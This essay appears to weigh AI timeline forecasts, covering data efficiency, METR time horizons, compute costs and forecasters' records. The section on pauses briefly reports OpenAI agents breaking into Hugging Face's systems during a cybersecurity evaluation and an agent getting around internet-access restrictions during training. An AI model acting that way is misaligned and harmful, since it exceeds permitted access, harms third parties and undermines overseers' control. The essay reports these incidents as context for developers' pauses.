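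A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has had more than 100,000 times as much text. One possible explanation is that evolution did much of the learning for us. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly too, he suspects that they have a better way of learning than models do.

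But the model's training text also covers hundreds of professions, and no person learns them all from 220 million words. It seems fairer to ask how much more data a trained model needs to learn one new skill.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can need many attempts to learn a skill. A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit, however long the attempt was, which Karpathy compares to sucking supervision through a straw. If a skill took 10,000 graded attempts of one minute each, a single machine could finish them in a week. If each attempt took a month, the machine would need more than 800 years. A company could run all the attempts at once, but it would first have to find 10,000 different month-long projects and a reliable way to grade them.

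The best counter-evidence is what models learn without any change to their weights. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can learn the rules of a small, orderly game from about as much experience as a person needs. Physical skills look much harder, and RoboJEPA's developers were already running short of robot data. Poor data efficiency may therefore delay robots for much longer than it delays AI that works on a screen.

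### Reliability over long tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and running the model six times on each. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The model itself may take much less time.

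*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

The 80% horizon is far shorter. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve has the form

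P(success)/P(failure) = (50% horizon / task length)^k

and the two figures imply that k is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher levels of reliability, it would give these lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and may be badly wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

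Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance at all. Karpathy, drawing on his time at Tesla, makes a related point that he calls the march of nines. Getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes as much again. This would explain why self-driving cars seemed nearly ready for so many years.

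However, a model can be reliable on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned to recognise the tasks in the first group could rely on it for those. The 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. A gap between the two as wide as Opus 4.5's is a little more than three doublings, or about 14 months at four months each. If that trend continues, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would delay each milestone by a year or so. Requiring 99% might delay it by much more.

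Measurements are getting worse as models improve. METR says that its mid-2026 set of tasks can't reliably measure values above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) also criticises the small, biased sample of people and the artificial tasks, which a program can score and in which a single mistake rarely ruins everything.

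Some of these problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the growth rate, but the analysis couldn't test this.

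Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data on real work to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's graph gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is partly because a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, so the same task counts as shorter. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

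Agents are nevertheless improving at real work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in the autumn, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from staff changing which tasks they delegated rather than from better models. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

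METR released a new version of its graph in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Completing longer well-defined tasks wouldn't enable models to design useful ones.

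### What the computation costs

A method can work and still be too expensive to use. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures this by comparing how much people and agents must spend to get the same improvement. Agents are usually the better deal at small budgets, and the horizon is the budget at which people and agents are equally good value.

METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, costing $2,500. Six models then tried to improve the record with up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so beyond a few thousand dollars, hiring a person was still cheaper. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while GPT-5.5 and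 Claude Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

The models in that test were older than Astra, and OpenAI's own spending suggests that agents are worth a lot to its researchers. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at public prices, up from $1,500 in September. The October rate would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. When OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up at least 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents, or at least 30% of its computing power. These are the opinions of people who build the product, but they also know better than most what it can do.

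Prices are falling at the same time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Cost therefore seems unlikely to delay a working method by more than a few years. It could matter more for research, because finding a new method means paying for the failed attempts too.

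### Pauses, chips and power

Progress can also slow because developers choose to pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

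These pauses were short compared with the years in the delay calculation. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after it announced the broader pause. At Anthropic, two of the three training runs that METR identified ended between August and October, around the time chief executive Dario Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

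Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects very rapid progress by default but accepts that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments agreed to limit it. The length of the delay would depend mostly on politics, which benchmark trends do little to predict. A serious accident could make such an agreement more likely, while competition between companies or countries could make it less likely.

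Supplies of chips and electricity are another limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimated in September that the largest operating AI data centre drew about 946 megawatts. If that figure doubled every year, a single site would need about 7.6 gigawatts by 2029, more than New York City uses on average. Chip factories, power stations and transmission lines all take years to build, so growth this fast probably can't last long.

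This wouldn't stop progress, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. But it would make the accelerating column in the earlier table less plausible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration should fade when spending growth slows.

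### Barriers that fell without a new principle

Some obstacles in AI have also turned out to be much smaller than they looked. In the 2016 interview, Bengio said that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and reasonably answer any question about it, and that "we are still far from that". He also thought the field was "missing something big" because networks learned from labelled examples, while people and animals mostly learn without labels. Within about seven years, language models could answer such questions, and they had learned mainly by predicting unlabelled text, which was an old idea. By 2023 Bengio credited scale for the progress and thought that minor changes to the algorithms might close the remaining gap.

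Mitchell's 2021 paper was overtaken even faster, by the release of ChatGPT the following year. It lists conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than people expected.

Olympiad mathematics is the clearest case for reasoning. In 2024, Google DeepMind needed specialised systems and a formal language to reach the silver-medal standard. A year later, language models reached gold using written steps and reinforcement learning, both of which researchers already knew. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

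From outside, the barrier had looked like a sign that something fundamental was missing, but it fell within about a year of the first reasoning models. People can disagree about whether training a model on its own successful chains of thought was a new principle or a new combination of old ones.

But the barriers that fell this way all involved tasks with either a huge amount of text to learn from or an automatic way to check the answers. Housekeeping robots have neither, and they have made the least progress of the three technologies on Mitchell's list. Keeping useful notes over a long software project may be more like olympiad mathematics, because engineers can test the finished program and reward the habits that led to it. Learning a colleague's unwritten preferences has no such test, so it is more likely to be the next major obstacle.

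## Two or three years, or two decades: the estimates compared

Bengio accepted in 2023 that an unseen obstacle might hold AI back, but in his June FAQ he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or roughly mid-2028 to mid-2043. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. In August 2023 he again gave 5 to 20 years in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, but with 90% confidence and for human-level AI. Soon afterwards TIME reported that he and Hinton had separately estimated 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms people at all tasks.

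Those are three different events. Bengio's June definition of superhuman AI, for instance, allows for some tasks that people do better. He has reason to expect the events close together, since he agrees with Hinton that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. Computers can share what they learn far faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. Even so, a range that stays the same for three events and two levels of confidence is probably a rounded judgment, and the difference between 90% and 95% doesn't mean much.

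His later statements are less exact. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) reports that he thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades "or even the next few years". In January 2026, Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) summarised his view as a range: AI could do most human tasks within five years, or progress could be slower if the technology hits unseen limits. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that a month later he called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" because systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. If he is right, people may never agree on whether his 2023 forecast came true.

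He gave no number in his latest statement, to CBS News in November 2026. He said that he now thinks things could go wrong earlier than he had expected, because of the Hugging Face incident and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Who is forecasting what

The shortest estimates come from people who forecast the automation of AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes about a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider research projects that take months. Their co-authors include Clark, Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

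The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November forecasts for both. Zvi gives his own estimate for the first.

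Surveys and forecasting sites mostly ask about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who signs up, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences.

| Who | When | Event | Estimate and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | June 2023 | AI outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 5 to 20 years (95% interval) |
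| Bengio | August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years (90% confidence) |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047, if science continues without major disruption |
| Demis Hassabis | July 2025 | AI has all the cognitive abilities people have | 50% by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | About ten years |
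| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result | 5 to 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
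| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
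| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

None of these people or groups forecasts explicit reasoning or causal inference specifically. Anyone who wants a date for either has to infer it from a forecast of something broader, which may also depend on robots, memory or cost.

LeCun and Marcus are harder to place in the table. LeCun hopes that his research will be on a good path within five years, not that a system will be finished by then. Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI won't manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If Marcus wins, it would show only that very short estimates were wrong.

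### What definitions explain

Clark's estimate and the expert panel's are about 22 years apart, but both could be right. Clark's is about AI research, which is mostly digital and often produces a score that shows whether a change helped. The panel's definition also covers teaching, law, management and every other mainly non-physical job, so a system could meet Clark's standard and still fall well short of the panel's.

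How long it would stay short depends on whether automated research speeds itself up. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, for the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than better AI enlarges the research workforce, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

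On those figures, the panel's event would probably follow Clark's by a few years at most. But Chan and colleagues say the estimates of r rest on limited data. They also note that this kind of acceleration may be impossible if experiments need proportionally more computation as models grow, and the evidence on that is mixed. Training runs can take three months or more, and fields such as biology may have to wait for slow real-world results. So someone can consistently accept both Clark's date and the panel's only if they expect obstacles like these to be severe.

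The two Metaculus questions show more directly how the definition affects the estimate, because both draw on the site's forecasters. The estimate for the question with stricter tests is four years later. Those tests include having a robot assemble a model car from written instructions, which matters little to someone interested only in reasoning.

The panel's 2050 is also easy to misread because it is conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster who holds both median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of

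0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

That forecaster's unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel, which also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical occupations. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder event a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel puts the easier one around 2050. The panel answered six months earlier, before Astra's release and METR's study of Anthropic, but it would have to move its median by about two decades to agree. Zvi differs much less from the AI Futures Project on a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, putting the chance under 50% but "not so far under".

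Some widely quoted estimates concern the harm AI could do rather than its ability. Fortune (2025) reports that Bengio expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years, and possibly sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very many people or overthrow the government. AI could do great harm without being as good as people at most jobs, so neither estimate gives a date for AGI. Mother Jones also reports that even most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

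### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project's milestone for programming is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group first estimated its arrival date from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether to expect the trend to speed up.

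They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they measure how long it takes for uplift minus 1 to double:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)]

In an invented example, AI makes engineers twice as fast, an Automated Coder would make them 17 times as fast, and the gain over unaided speed doubles every six months. The gain must grow from 1 to 16, which takes log₂(16/1) = 4 doublings, or two years. If engineers exaggerate and are now only 1.5 times as fast, the milestone takes one more doubling and arrives six months later. If the gain doubles every nine months, the original estimate becomes three years. A wrong starting point changes the estimate fairly little, but the method requires a reliable growth rate and continued growth.

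In November the group estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI increases their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports for its research | Late 2027 |
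| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods rely on METR's partly redacted study or on Anthropic's own figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but Mother Jones reports that she also thinks the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

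The last method has another problem. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This mismatch could mean that the model is wrong, the measurement is wrong, or both.

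Suppose that METR's method would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if it weren't. (These percentages are invented.) Someone who trusted the old model and started at 4% should then believe in the speed-up with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.80)/(0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20) ≈ 0.14

The last row of the table assumes that it is real. That makes sense if the measurement is much better than in this example, or if the old model deserves little trust. Lifland and colleagues do think their model went wrong somewhere but haven't reached a strong conclusion about where. When they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the filtered model gave a later date.

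### Listing what is missing

Sutskever, Hassabis and Karpathy start from abilities that today's systems lack and estimate how long researchers will need to add them. This approach can account for abilities that benchmarks leave out, such as learning on the job. But the list may be incomplete, and nobody has a good way to predict when a discovery will happen. Karpathy told Patel that the problems looked solvable but difficult, and that after some fifteen years in the field, a decade felt about right to him. Other researchers with similar experience can have a different impression.

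In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the probability of AGI, which were 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. One entrant used the dispute over symbols to argue that both should be close to zero.

The entrant's main example was the programming language Python. A formal grammar defines which lines of Python are valid, but a language model learns to write valid lines from examples. Python 3.8 added a new operator, :=. A programmer can look it up in the grammar and use it immediately, while a model trained only on older code has no examples from which to learn that it is valid. The entrant concluded that networks imitate the output of rule systems without having the rules, and so will fail at planning and creative work. The entrant also argued that combining networks with hand-built symbolic systems wouldn't help, because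 those systems had already proved unworkable.

The example shows a real limit on learning from old text, but the step from there to a probability is weak. Let S be the claim that AGI needs explicit symbols. Then

P(AGI) = P(S) × P(AGI given S) + P(not S) × P(AGI given not S)

Someone might be 80% sure of S, and give AGI by 2043 a 15% chance if S is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The total is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which is the Future Fund's estimate. To get close to zero, the entrant has to be nearly certain that engineers will also fail both to build the symbols in and to make a network learn them, and the Python example is not evidence of that. The example also depends on the model being unable to look things up, but coding agents can read the new grammar and run the line to see if it works.

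### Asking many people

Polls don't rely on one person's impressions, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The wording alone produced this 69-year gap, which is three times the difference between Clark and the expert panel.

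The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the same survey's estimate for all tasks was 2060, so it moved 13 years in the year that ChatGPT became popular. Researchers who understand networks well aren't necessarily good at forecasting, and most probably hadn't thought about the question for long.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covered method instead of dates, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with what Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote in 2021, but it is hard to turn into a forecast, because respondents could count reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as part of the current approach or as a departure from it. Most of the 76% could still claim to have been right if AGI came from a modest addition to today's models.

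### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI test scores in mathematics have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a collection of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Language models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

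An event with a 2.3% chance happens occasionally, so one miss proves little. But the forecasts for MATH and the olympiad both underestimated progress, and the experts' estimates, though better than the superforecasters', were also far too low.

Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs have more often been too early. Simon's prediction and the promises of self-driving cars are two examples. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider wrote that the US Air Force expected machines to be doing much military problem-solving on their own by 1980. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers.

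The best recent example in programming is Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, his own company, was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. He was too early even there, but someone who dismissed the prediction would have been further off.

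Forecasters seem to underestimate how fast AI improves at a well-defined test and to overestimate how much of a job the test covers. A fair count of these errors would need a list of forecasts fixed in advance, as in a forecasting tournament, because people tend to remember the most embarrassing examples on each side.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028, and 2027 was only the most likely single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

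In August the group reported that its estimates had barely changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. By November, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had dropped from about 2030 to 2027. Publishing these revisions is good practice, and specific dates are much easier to check than a vague "few years". But a forecast that moved three years in three months should probably have had a wider range. Zvi complains that many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

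### Who was right in 2023

Whether the breakthrough was a few years or a few decades away in 2023 depends on which of the four meanings of "breakthrough" one uses.

AI systems reached human-level scores on reasoning tests in a few years, as the shorter estimates predicted, rather than in decades. A gold-medal score at the Olympiad took two years, and by September 2026 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

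Progress on reliable generalisation to new conditions has been faster than the long estimates implied, but the problem isn't solved. Models have succeeded with unfamiliar games and open problems in mathematics, which are orderly settings where a wrong step usually becomes apparent. The short estimate hasn't yet come true for conditions as messy as an unfamiliar workplace.

Deep learning has made less progress in inferring causes correctly from evidence. Astra failed more than half of the fault-finding tests in simulated greenhouses and similar systems, and nearly all of those with two independent causes. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a summary of an April interview, still describes generalising to new conditions as a longstanding challenge for neural networks. Bengio hopes causal structure will improve this generalisation. Three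 years was therefore too short an estimate if the goal is correct causal inference. It is unclear whether reaching that goal will take a few more years or decades, because the test is new and has no earlier scores to show a trend.

AGI hasn't arrived by any of the stricter definitions in the table, and Bengio's interval for superhuman AI doesn't begin until mid-2028. If he split the 5% outside that interval evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave an earlier arrival a 2.5% chance. The AI Futures Project now gives a more demanding event at least a 35% chance of happening before 2028. If it does, Bengio's 2023 estimate, which people criticised at the time as too short, will have been too long.
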